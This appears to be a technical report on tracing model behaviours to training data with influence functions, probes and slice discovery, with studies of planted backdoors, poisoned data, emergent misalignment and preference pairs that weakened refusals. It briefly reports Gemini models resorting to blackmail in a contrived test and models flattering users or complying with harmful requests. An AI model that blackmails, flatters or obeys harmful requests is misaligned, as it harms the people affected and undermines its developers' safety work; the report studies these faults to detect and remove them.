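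The question behind all of them is counterfactual: what would the model do if its developers had left these examples out? Write φ for a number that measures the behaviour, such as the share of answers that are harmful. The effect of leaving out an example is then

φ(model trained without it) − φ(model trained with it)

The direct way to trace a behaviour to training examples is to retrain the model without some of them and check whether the behaviour changes, much as Feldman and Zhang did with small image networks. Retraining a large language model even a few dozen times would usually cost too much.

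Leaving out one example at a time can also miss a bad slice completely. Suppose a model gives the majority label among the 11 nearest training examples, and nine of those come from a bad source and carry the same wrong label. Removing any one of the nine leaves the majority wrong, so each example's effect is zero, even though removing all nine may well correct the answer. An investigator who suspects a slice therefore has to test it as a group.

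### The influence function

Statisticians developed the influence function to predict the effect without retraining. The steps below follow the derivation in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026).

Let z₁ to zₙ be the n training examples and θ the model's parameters. L(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on example zᵢ. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that make the average loss as low as possible:

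(1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Now give one of the examples, z, a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become θ̂(ε), which minimise

(1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)] + ε × L(z, θ)

Setting ε = 0 changes nothing, while setting ε = −1/n makes the extra term cancel z's share of the average, which has the same effect as leaving z out.

The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter. At a minimum every slope is zero, so

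(1/n) × [∇L(z₁, θ̂(ε)) + … + ∇L(zₙ, θ̂(ε))] + ε × ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

This is true for every small ε, so the left side stays at zero as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε is zero too. Taking that derivative at ε = 0 gives

H × dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

Here dθ̂/dε is how fast the best parameters move as z gains weight. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average loss, showing how quickly each slope changes when each parameter moves. The other term, ∇L(z, θ̂), is the pull of z itself. Solving for the movement gives

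dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. The same pull moves the parameters further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply.

The last step goes from the parameters to the behaviour. ∇φ lists how much φ changes with each parameter, and the symbol ᵀ means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. By the chain rule,

influence of z on φ = dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

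Multiplying this influence by −1/n predicts how much φ would change if z were left out. If φ measures something bad, a positive influence means that z makes it worse.

### A case small enough to check

Suppose a toy model with one parameter θ is trained on the numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and its loss on a number z is ½(z − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ̂ = 2. The behaviour being traced is the mean itself, so φ = θ and ∇φ = 1. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so H = 1. The gradient of the loss on 6 is θ̂ − z = 2 − 6 = −4, so the influence of 6 is −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4.

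Multiplying by −1/5 gives a predicted change of −0.8 from dropping the 6. The true change is −1, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 1.

The prediction falls short because the formula applies the slope at ε = 0 all the way to ε = −1/5. The exact slope here is 4/(1 + ε)², which rises from 4 to 6.25 over that range.

The error is tiny when one example is removed from a large dataset. With 1,000 numbers, the formula would predict 99.9% of the true change. But if 20% of the numbers are removed, their scores always add up to 80% of the true change, however many numbers there are. An influence function is therefore more reliable for ranking examples than for predicting the effect of removing a large group.

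The problems are worse for neural networks, because the derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the model has reached it, and neither is normally true of a network. H is also enormous, with 121 trillion entries for a network of 11 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Researchers therefore use approximations, such as the diagonal of H alone, H for the last layer only, or EK-FAC, which approximates H for each layer using much smaller tables.

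### Cheaper methods

Gradient similarity drops H and scores each example by −∇φᵀ∇L(z, θ̂), which approximates how one more training step on z would change the behaviour. TracIn, a well-known variant, adds up these scores over copies of the model saved during training. Both still need a gradient for every training example. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes gradients over the parameters as noisy and slow to compute, and instead scores examples by the model's internal representations and their gradients.

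The simplest representation method, which needs no gradients, runs a training example and an example of the behaviour through the model and measures how similar their internal activations are.

A probe is a direction in those activations, v, that tracks a behaviour such as malice or flattery. Kowal and colleagues use one in two ways. In Concept Influence, they keep the influence formula but let φ be how strongly the model's activations point along v, so that the score concerns the behaviour in general and not the wording of one answer. They also show that two much faster scores are rough approximations of it. The first, projection difference, is

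v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

where a is the activation for an answer to the same prompt and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. The subtraction matters because an example can't teach the model much if the model would have given a similar answer anyway. The second, the vector filter, leaves out the subtraction and is simply v · a(training answer). That saves the time the model would spend writing its own answers.

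In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Goodfire, an interpretability company, adapted the idea to preference data. The researchers took 150 harmful requests that a model refused before a round of preference training and obeyed afterwards. To get a probe, they averaged the difference in activations between the model's two answers to each request. A training pair scores high if the difference in activations between its preferred and rejected answers points in the same direction as the probe.

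The last option is to have another language model read each example and judge how harmful it is. This doesn't require access to the trained model, but it measures how harmful an example looks, which may differ from how much that model learns from it.

| Method | Access to the model | Also needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Weights and gradients | Examples of the behaviour, an estimate of H | 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples, plus estimating H |
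| Concept Influence | Weights and gradients | A probe, test prompts, an estimate of H | 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, plus estimating H |
| Gradient similarity | Weights and gradients | Examples of the behaviour | About $320 for 378,000 pairs |
| Projection difference | Activations | A probe, the model's own answers | 142 seconds per 1,000 examples |
| Vector filter | Activations | A probe | 57 seconds per 1,000 examples |
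| Goodfire's probe | Activations | Answers from before and after training | About $30 for 378,000 pairs, once built |
| Language model as judge | None | A description of the behaviour | $500 for 378,000 pairs |

The times come from Kowal and colleagues and the dollar figures from Goodfire. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, which was probably much higher. To find suitable requests, the researchers generated 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they collected 100 answers with an added formatting instruction and 100 without it from each of the two versions of the model. A language model then scored all of the roughly 3.2 million answers. Someone who already had 150 good requests would avoid most of this work.

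Other methods handle H with less compute. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods on language models, found that one of them, DataInf, was markedly faster than EK-FAC.

Every method here requires the training data, and all but the judge also require access to a model's internals. A buyer who can only send prompts to a finished model can't use any of them. Someone buying a dataset could use the vector filter to score the records with an open model before paying for any training, because the filter works on a model that hasn't yet trained on the data.

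### Two methods can disagree and both be right

Attribution methods often rank the same examples in very different orders. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that this is often because the methods measure different things, although researchers usually blame the approximations. An example's influence depends on how the investigator measures the behaviour, what they do to the example (remove it, say, or give it a little extra weight), and how the model then adjusts.

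One experiment used pictures of clothes and a model simple enough to have a single minimum, so that the effects of training examples could be calculated accurately. Using a different measure of the behaviour still changed how the examples ranked. Rankings based on one extra training step, which is what gradient similarity estimates, had almost nothing in common with rankings based on letting the model settle at a new minimum, which is what the influence function estimates.

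The choice of measure also matters in practice. Li and colleagues randomly gave wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network on them all. They then looked for the training examples that most harmed the network's answers on another 5,000 photographs with verified labels. They measured harm separately by the loss, by the network's raw score for the right answer, and by that answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. The table shows what share of the 4,500 examples ranked most harmful by each measure had wrong labels.

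| Method | Loss | Raw score | Lead over closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence function | 65% | 49% | 78% |

Picking at random gave 20%, and representation similarity gave 22%. Representation similarity doesn't use labels, so a photograph of a cat counts as similar to other photographs of cats whatever its label is.

Loss is the usual default, but it was the wrong choice for two of the three methods. When Li and colleagues removed the 4,500 examples that TracIn ranked highest and retrained the model, test accuracy rose by 3.2 points using the raw score and by only 1.1 points using the loss. A buyer who has no planted errors to check against wouldn't know which combination to trust, but could test the combinations first by planting some wrong labels in a copy of the data and seeing which one finds them.

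This test was also easier than finding a bad slice would be, because the errors were scattered at random and the 5,000 verified photographs covered all ten classes equally. If the verified set contained nothing like the records from a bad source, φ would not reflect the harm there and the scores would be of little use.

### Mislabelled X-rays

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested one-sided errors, which are closer to what a careless source might produce. In a set of handwritten 4s and 9s, they relabelled a fifth of the 9s as 4s. They then averaged each training image's influence on all the test digits the network got wrong. At a suitable cut-off, this average flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the right ones. For one misread digit, the ten most harmful training images were all mislabelled.

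They then tried chest X-rays from CheXpert, changing 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) to negative. The images with altered labels still tended to have higher scores, but this time their scores overlapped much more with those of the other images. Of the ten most harmful training images for one misdiagnosed X-ray, only three had altered labels.

Jørgensen and colleagues consider three out of ten to be better than chance, since 20% of the labels were wrong, but ten images for one patient are too few to show much. With a 20% error rate, ten images picked at random would include three or more wrong labels about a third of the time. The result is somewhat stronger than that suggests, because they altered only positive labels. If about half of the images were positive, only 10% of all labels changed, and three or more wrong labels would turn up by chance about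 7% of the time.

Some of the other seven may have been wrong to begin with. The radiologists who re-checked CheXpert for Rafferty and Rajan disagreed with about a third of its labels for this finding. Influence scores don't distinguish planted errors from existing ones, so a test on a dataset this noisy probably understates how well the method works.

The result was probably also weak because the researchers calculated H only for the network's last layer. They also point out that the network may not have learned the X-rays very well. Several of the most harmful images had odd patterns or artefacts, so they would be worth checking even if their labels were right.

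### Planted faults in language models

Language models give long responses, which makes φ harder to choose. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on school science questions, some with wrong answers and some with explanations that belonged to other questions. They scored each ranking of the training examples by AUPRC, which is 1 if all the bad examples come first and about equal to the share of bad examples if the order is random. For finding the wrong answers, measuring the behaviour by the answer alone gave 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the method, while measuring it by the explanation gave 0.11 to 0.13. For finding the mismatched explanations, gradient similarity scored 0.60 using the explanation and 0.24 using the answer's margin over the closest alternative. An auditor who measures the wrong part of the response could conclude that the data is clean.

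Li and colleagues also planted a backdoor that was active only when a trigger appeared in a certain context. The training data included the same trigger in other contexts, with correct answers, so a method that only searched for the trigger would flag harmless examples. When TracIn used the raw score of the planted answer, about 95% of the examples in its top 5% were poisoned, compared with 57% when it used the loss on the whole response. Removing the top 10% of the raw-score ranking and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 81% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions. For the three other gradient methods, at most 32% of the examples in the top 5% were poisoned. Representation similarity averaged 67% but varied widely between runs, and it flagged harmless trigger examples twice as often as random selection did.

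TracIn's advantage may come from copies of the model saved during training, which show when the fault developed. A seller is unlikely to provide these copies.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues found plain influence functions ineffective at picking out harmful training records, so they scored individual tokens instead. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026) suggests this is because even an unsafe text contains ordinary words and harmless facts, which blur its representation. Its method reduces the effect of those words before comparing the training data with a small set of unsafe examples. In tests on jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) and gender bias, it outperformed the best existing methods, most of which were classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text.

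*DATE-LM* also compared attribution with a classifier of this kind, WildGuard. In one setting, removing the 30 examples that a gradient method ranked as most unsafe improved the retrained model more than removing WildGuard's top 30.

Kowal and colleagues tested their methods on emergent misalignment, using four datasets in which half the examples were bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school maths. They ranked the examples, removed the top or bottom ones, retrained Qwen2.5-7B and had a language model rate how "evil" its answers were. Removing the top examples lowered the rating on every dataset, and Concept Influence did best overall. Training on only the top 10–20% could make the model more evil than training on the full dataset.

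The fast scores did about as well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour, as with medical advice and opinions. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. This makes sense, since the text of a wrong sum contains nothing malicious for a probe to detect. The method that needs the least computation is therefore weakest where the link between data and behaviour is least obvious, which is where an auditor most needs help.

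Standard influence functions had a different weakness. They traced an answer about violent revenge to training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The answer had mentioned identity checks and free speech laws, so the method was apparently matching incidental content. Concept Influence traced the same answer to text about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

A further test used a language model with only 33 million parameters, trained to write hostile text after a trigger. Without using any knowledge of the trigger, the method compared the model's internal features before and after training and ranked the training data by the new features. The ranking's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was 0.946. Because the model was small and the fault crude, the test shows little more than that such tracing is possible in principle.

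They also tried a real dataset of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of which were toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and the score for following instructions from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8. The reduction in data is impressive, but the safety gain is harder to judge because even the worst evil rating was very low.

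### Not all bad advice is equally harmful

Most of these tests measured how well a method separated bad examples from good ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues at EleutherAI (2026) studied what happens when all the examples are bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, then asked it 44 unrelated questions, ten times each. A second language model scored the answers and classified about 45% as misaligned.

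To calculate influence, the researchers weighted each of the ten answers to a question by how far its score was from the average for that question. Good and bad answers therefore counted in opposite directions, and features common to both, such as being in English, cancelled out. The researchers removed a fifth of the training data at a time, choosing it in different ways, and retrained the model 12 times for each choice.

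| 1,180 examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The scores carry information, since random removal had no effect. But a 5-point reduction is small for removing a fifth of the data, and the remaining 4,720 examples were all still bad. Even the low-ranked examples were harmful. A model trained on only the least influential 5% (295 examples) gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for a model trained on a more influential 5%.

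The rise to almost 55% is more surprising, because it came from removing bad advice. Mild answers among the least influential may have diluted the worse ones. One, for example, recommended a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. The most influential answers were blunter; one told someone to avoid all courses, post randomly on social media and hope for the best.

Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but the link was only moderate. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples on qualities like these, but choosing training data by those ratings had a weaker effect than choosing it by influence scores. They don't have a convincing account of what makes an example influential. Part of it may be how well an example teaches the task, since a model trained on the least influential 20% also gave bad career advice less often,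 slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%.

WildGuard was at a disadvantage in this test because it correctly classified all the advice as harmful, so it could separate the examples only by small differences in its confidence. The researchers therefore ran a second test with half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence function. Filtering with WildGuard also removed more of the bad advice, but the models retrained after influence-based removal were slightly less misaligned. For a buyer whose data mixes good and bad examples, a harmfulness filter works nearly as well as the influence function and needs no access to the model.

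In the main test, gradient similarity did almost as well as the full influence function, even though Li and colleagues had found the two nearly unrelated on pictures of clothes. Gradient similarity is much faster, so Paulo and colleagues used it to compare ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. All of them became misaligned after training on the same data, but the examples that mattered most differed between models. On wrong advice about cars, the correlation between two models' rankings was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and on career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

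Removing examples from OLMo's training data generally had a smaller effect when the researchers chose them using another model's scores instead of OLMo's own. Scores from models in the same family didn't reliably agree either. A seller who has cleaned a dataset using one model therefore can't promise the same benefit to a buyer who trains another. To get the full benefit, the buyer would have to recalculate the scores on the model it plans to use.

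## Does removing the suspect examples remove the behaviour?

Removing suspect examples tends to remove a behaviour that the model would not have learned without them, but it tends to fail when the model already had the behaviour and almost any training data would have brought it out. This difference probably explains why two studies from 2026, both using data that nobody had deliberately spoiled, reached nearly opposite results.

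Removing suspect examples works most reliably for classifiers trained on wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, removing the flagged examples and retraining raised accuracy in all 22 tests with wrong labels, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by less than 2 points either way. Language models are harder to repair because a model can learn several things from one answer. When Paulo and colleagues removed the most influential bad career advice, for example, misalignment fell only slightly.

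### Preference data that weakened refusals

The research institute Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo language models, along with copies of each model from the main stages of training. In the Goodfire study, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared copies of OLMo 2 7B from just before and just after preference training. Both copies refused when asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request included a 50-word limit, the earlier copy still refused every time, but the later one complied 95% of the time.

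This fault was unintentional. Ai2 used a pool of 20 language models to write several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen answer from the rest became the rejected one. If GPT-4o gave more credit for following instructions than for refusing, a harmful answer could get a higher grade than a refusal.

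To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri scored all 378,000 with the probe described earlier, v, which points from refusing to complying. For each pair, they took the difference between the two answers' average activations in the earlier copy of the model:

d = a(preferred answer) − a(rejected answer)

The pair's score is the cosine similarity between d and v:

score = (d · v) / (|d| × |v|)

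Dividing by the lengths |d| and |v| keeps the score between −1 and 1, so a pair can't score highly just because its two answers are very different.

In one pair with a score of 0.58, the prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the poem was preferred over a refusal. In the lowest-scoring pairs, down to −0.63, the refusal was preferred. The data therefore contained examples of both preferences, and the model learned the wrong one for requests with a formatting instruction.

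The researchers then changed the data, repeated the preference training and tested each new model on 120 requests of this kind from real users.

| Change to the preference data | Share of pairs affected | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 8% | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 8% | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four models | Perhaps 37% | 84% |

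Swapping probably worked better than removal because a mislabelled pair pushes the model towards complying. Removing the pair ends that push, while swapping its labels pushes the model the other way. But swapping does harm if the original label was right, and some of the 30,000 pairs were probably labelled correctly. Scores on a maths test fell slightly after swapping and did not noticeably change after removal. Both methods made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

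Dropping whole source models worked better than dropping individual pairs by score, possibly because a model's bad behaviour also appears in pairs that score too low to be flagged. To choose which models to drop, the researchers calculated what share of each model's preferred answers fell in the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs, then dropped the four with the highest shares.

Dropping four models probably removed far more data, though, so the two results aren't directly comparable. If all 20 models supplied equally many answers, the chance that neither answer in a pair came from those four is 16/20 × 15/19, or about 63%. Dropping them would then remove the other 37%, or about 140,000 pairs. The researchers also tried four ways of ranking the models, which picked four different sets, and the 84% appears to be the best of the four results. That result is good evidence that recording each answer's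 source is useful, but weaker evidence that these particular models caused the behaviour.

A similar fault turned up in Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) reports that many of the prompts that weakened the model's refusals presented a harmful request as fiction. Correcting the data or the training restored the refusals and kept a similar gain in general ability. But the same corrections only partly stopped the model from inventing web links on sensitive topics and from flattering people who asked nonsensical physics questions. Goodfire is building the method into a product, so it has an interest in good results. Ai2 (2026) also attributes part of the lost safety to pairs that rewarded compliance, and says the problem could be traced because every preferred and rejected answer was public.

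In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), the technical paper behind that work, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues rewrote the answers to 5% of the training prompts to plant a trait such as formality, overconfidence or a tendency to mention goblins. They then tried four ways of preventing the model from learning it. For broad traits, which are spread through a whole answer, removing the words that carried the trait was less reliable than changing the prompts, the model's activations or the reward.

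### Habits that survived removal

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported much worse results for OLMo 3 in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They took a copy of the 7B model that had not yet been fine-tuned as a chatbot and trained it on 25,000 of Ai2's fine-tuning examples. They then chose seven behaviours that had become more common:

- using bold text and other formatting
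- presenting both sides of an argument
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests.

For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the examples with a probe, a comparison of activations, an influence function and a language-model judge. They removed the top 10%, or 2,500 examples, and retrained the model. In a second round, they removed 25%.

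Refusal was the only behaviour that fell reliably further after removing the highest-ranked examples than after removing random ones. About 50 training examples (0.2%) contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 2,500 highest-ranked examples did not make the model use such phrases any less. Removing the examples one probe ranked highest seemed to reduce mentions of ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had barely learned to act as a chatbot and scored low on the other behaviours too. Deleting the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text, which is surprising enough to need replication.

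Rosser and Lee first checked that their methods could find bad data. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which made it misaligned on unrelated questions. Then they removed 6,000 examples, chosen in different ways, and retrained.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Bad advice removed | Bad share of remaining data | Misaligned answers |
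|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 50% | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 4,249 | 29% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 32% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 24% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 3% | 0% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0% | 0% |

Filtering the data with the judge worked as well as filtering it by known source. The influence function removed slightly more bad advice than the comparison of activations did, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers, so it matters which bad examples remain as well as how many. The test was easy, because the bad advice made up half of the data and was all about money. It shows that the methods can find a large, recognisable group of bad examples, but it doesn't show whether they can find 50 examples behind an everyday habit.

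Rosser and Lee also used a much smaller setup than a real training run, with about 1% of the fine-tuning data and only a small set of added parameters trained. Their model gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. With 100 test questions per behaviour, they could easily have missed a small effect. The judge's instructions for the "feelings" behaviour were about deference and reluctance to disagree, so the judge may have given too low a rank to some examples that simply used the phrase.

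Filtering other real data has had mixed results. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a language model to flag suspicious examples in UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. Models trained without those examples usually chose fewer misaligned answers on multiple-choice tests, but in open-ended conversations they were hardly better than models trained on everything. A developer who checked only the multiple-choice scores could therefore think the problem was fixed.

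### Taught by a slice or brought out by training

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviours they studied came from the model learning to act as an assistant. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 had trained on text that included chat answers and worked-out reasoning. It may therefore have been able to write in the usual style of an assistant, and fine-tuning may only have made it do so more consistently.

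Fine-tuning the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still brought out most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. If coding problems alone can bring out a habit, removing a quarter of a mixed dataset will leave enough data to do the same. In that case no single slice is responsible for the habit, even though an attribution method will still rank some examples highest.

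Refusal was different because it did not increase at all after training on coding problems alone. When Rosser and Lee added back the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal, the model began refusing again. They also started the original model's answers with "Okay", which made it behave more like an assistant without any training. This moved several behaviours towards, or all the way to, their fine-tuned levels, but refusal did not change. Together these tests are good evidence that a particular part of the data taught the model to refuse.

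The OLMo 2 fault also seems to have come from a small group of training examples. The model refused before preference training and complied afterwards, and in many of the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. These pairs were consistent with each other, and some of the models that wrote the answers supplied more of them than others. A filter could therefore identify these pairs, and removing them took away much of the data that was teaching the model to comply.

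In both studies, the behaviour that changed after filtering was refusal. OLMo 2 refused more once examples that taught it to comply were removed, and OLMo 3 refused less once examples that taught it to refuse were removed. Refusal may be easier to filter than other behaviours because it is usually obvious whether an answer refuses, whereas a liberal lean or a balanced tone can be present to some degree in thousands of answers.

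The studies also differ in other ways that could explain the results. One changed preference data and the other ordinary fine-tuning examples, and Rosser and Lee's training run was far smaller. Nobody has yet compared behaviours that training teaches with behaviours it brings out, across both kinds of training.

The distinction also doesn't predict every result. Fine-tuning also seems to have taught OLMo 3 to tell people that their feelings are valid, because starting the answer with "Okay" left much of the gap. Yet filtering didn't reduce this behaviour. When Rosser and Lee started from an earlier copy of the model, which had seen less chat-like text, removing the top 10% did have some effect on it. That fits their explanation, but they repeated the test for only two behaviours.

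Before spending money on attribution, a developer can check whether training is bringing out a habit the model already had. If the behaviour also appears after training on an unrelated part of the data, removing a small suspect slice is unlikely to help. This check takes one extra training run, while each attempt at filtering takes two, one with the suspect examples removed and one with random examples removed for comparison.

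### Replacing answers instead of removing them

When an example is removed, the model may handle the situation it covered using what it learned from similar examples. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, shows this with two odd traits of Gemini models: doubting that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test.

The researchers trained an early copy of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. The model picked up both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when they used OLMo's original answers, which came from other companies' models. The researchers then found a small set of prompts that mattered for each trait, 734 where an answer mentioned a date and 540 where an answer involved role play.

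Replacing Gemini's answers with OLMo's on only the relevant 5–7% of prompts removed the trait, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect. A likely reason is that the model learned from the replacement answers how to handle dates or role play properly, whereas with the prompts dropped it had to generalise from Gemini's other answers.

The result is clearer for date confusion than for blackmail, because the rate of blackmail changed after almost every replacement the team tried. In one case, using Gemini's answers on only 89 of the 10,000 prompts made blackmail more common. The experiments are preliminary, but they suggest that a slice can cause a trait even when deleting the slice doesn't change the trait.

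In a more systematic comparison published in September, Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used an influence function to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples, then selected the 1,600 predicted to most encourage declining and the 1,600 predicted to most discourage it. Deleting either group, or doubling its weight in training, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

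They then kept the prompts in each group but replaced the answers with stock refusals. The table shows how often each retrained model refused when it should have.

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random answers replaced | "Encouraging" group replaced | "Discouraging" group replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
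| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Replacing answers in the groups chosen by influence worked better than replacing random ones in every case, so the scores were useful for choosing where to intervene. Scores from the smallest model generally worked on the other three as well, which could reduce the compute needed to apply the method to large models. However, the experiment doesn't show that the original answers caused the behaviour. The stock refusals that replaced them are themselves a strong training signal, and the influence scores may only identify prompts where teaching the model to refuse works well.

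After Luo and colleagues replaced the "discouraging" group, the OLMo 2 7B model also declined more questions that it could have answered. When it declined a question, it was right to do so 68% of the time, down from 77% after training on the original data.

The trade-off was worse for harmful requests. Deleting the suspect examples barely changed OLMo 2 7B's score on a test of resisting jailbreaks, which went from 79% to 78%. Replacing the answers in those examples with safety refusals raised the score to as much as 88%, but lowered the model's score on a test of answering harmless questions that sound dangerous from 52% to 25%.

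Bad replacement answers can do far more damage than good ones repair. When Luo and colleagues replaced 1,600 randomly chosen answers with stock sentences agreeing to comply, the jailbreak score worsened from 79% to 35%. Those answers made up 2.5% of the data, the same share as the bad source in dataset B. Developers who rewrite suspect examples therefore need to check the new answers at least as carefully as the old ones.

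## How can an auditor find a bad slice that nobody has named?

People can trace a fault to training examples and remove them only if somebody has noticed the fault. An auditor checking a new model or dataset often has no known fault to start from, and the data may have no column that marks the bad slice. The auditor can still list possible slices in advance, read the model's mistakes, or have software search for groups of cases with many errors.

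### Listing, reading and searching

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried all three approaches on medical images. In the first, which they call schema completion, someone lists subgroups, labels every test case with its subgroup and scores the model on each one. They used it to measure the weak results for worn joints and subtle hip fractures. A professional body could standardise the list so that all sellers report on the same subgroups. But the list covers only the subgroups its author thought of, labelling takes a lot of expert time, and new treatments or diseases make the list out of date.

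In error auditing, an expert looks through the cases the model got wrong for something they have in common. A radiologist noticed the missing chest drains this way. The expert doesn't need a list of slices to check, but has to be able to see the pattern, and a rare slice may produce too few mistakes for one to show. If a model is 90% accurate on 2,000 test cases, a slice of ten cases that it always gets wrong accounts for only ten of its 200 mistakes.

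For the automatic search, the researchers used k-means clustering, which divides cases into a chosen number of clusters so that each case is close to its cluster's average. They applied it to the network's internal features, one class at a time, and tried two to five clusters. They then picked one cluster with many errors and one with few, and checked whether the two differed in their mix of known subgroups.

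| Class | Known subgroup | Share of the class | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain present | 80% | 17% | 84% |
| Carnivores (photographs) | Bears | 20% | 36% | 6% |
| Outdoor scenes (photographs) | Forests | 20% | 36% | 8% |
| Abnormal bones and joints (MURA) | Metal hardware | 11% | 29% | 26% |
| Abnormal bones and joints (MURA) | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 12% | 8% |

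A radiologist comparing the two lung clusters would probably notice the drains quickly. On MURA, the two clusters had almost the same mix of cases. Both had far less joint disease than the class as a whole, so most of the joint disease cases were apparently in clusters the method didn't pick out. Clustering can only separate cases whose features differ, and this network's features may not distinguish worn joints from other abnormal ones.

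### One search algorithm, step by step

Researchers call this search "slice discovery". Domino, a widely used algorithm from Eyuboglu and colleagues, needs labelled test cases and the model's prediction for each one, but no access to the model's internals.

Domino first uses a separate model, such as CLIP, to turn each case into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. CLIP was trained on captioned images to give a picture and a matching description similar vectors.

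It then clusters the cases by their content and their errors together. For a case with vector z, label y and prediction ŷ, the score for belonging to slice j is

P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ

P(j) is the slice's share of the data, and the other terms measure how common that vector, label and prediction are within the slice. The algorithm uses these scores to assign cases to slices, re-estimates each slice from its assigned cases, and repeats both steps until little changes.

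The exponent γ controls how much the model's errors count when cases are grouped into slices. Suppose two slices are the same size and a missed collapsed lung resembles both equally. In each slice, 90% of cases are labelled "collapsed", but the model answered "not collapsed" for 80% of the first slice and 10% of the second. With γ at 1, the label and prediction make the odds that the case belongs to the first slice (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.1), or 8 to 1. With γ at 0 they have no effect, and with γ at 2 the odds rise to 64 to 1. Setting γ very high groups mistakes that have little else in common, and setting it very low produces groups of similar cases on which the model may perform well.

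To describe a slice, Domino averages the slice's vectors and subtracts the average vector for its most common class, which leaves what is unusual about the slice. It then compares the result with the vectors of thousands of phrases and returns the closest phrase.

The last step is to confirm the slice on fresh data. Eyuboglu and colleagues found slices in one set of cases and scored them on another. An auditor should also collect new cases that fit the description and measure the model's accuracy on them.

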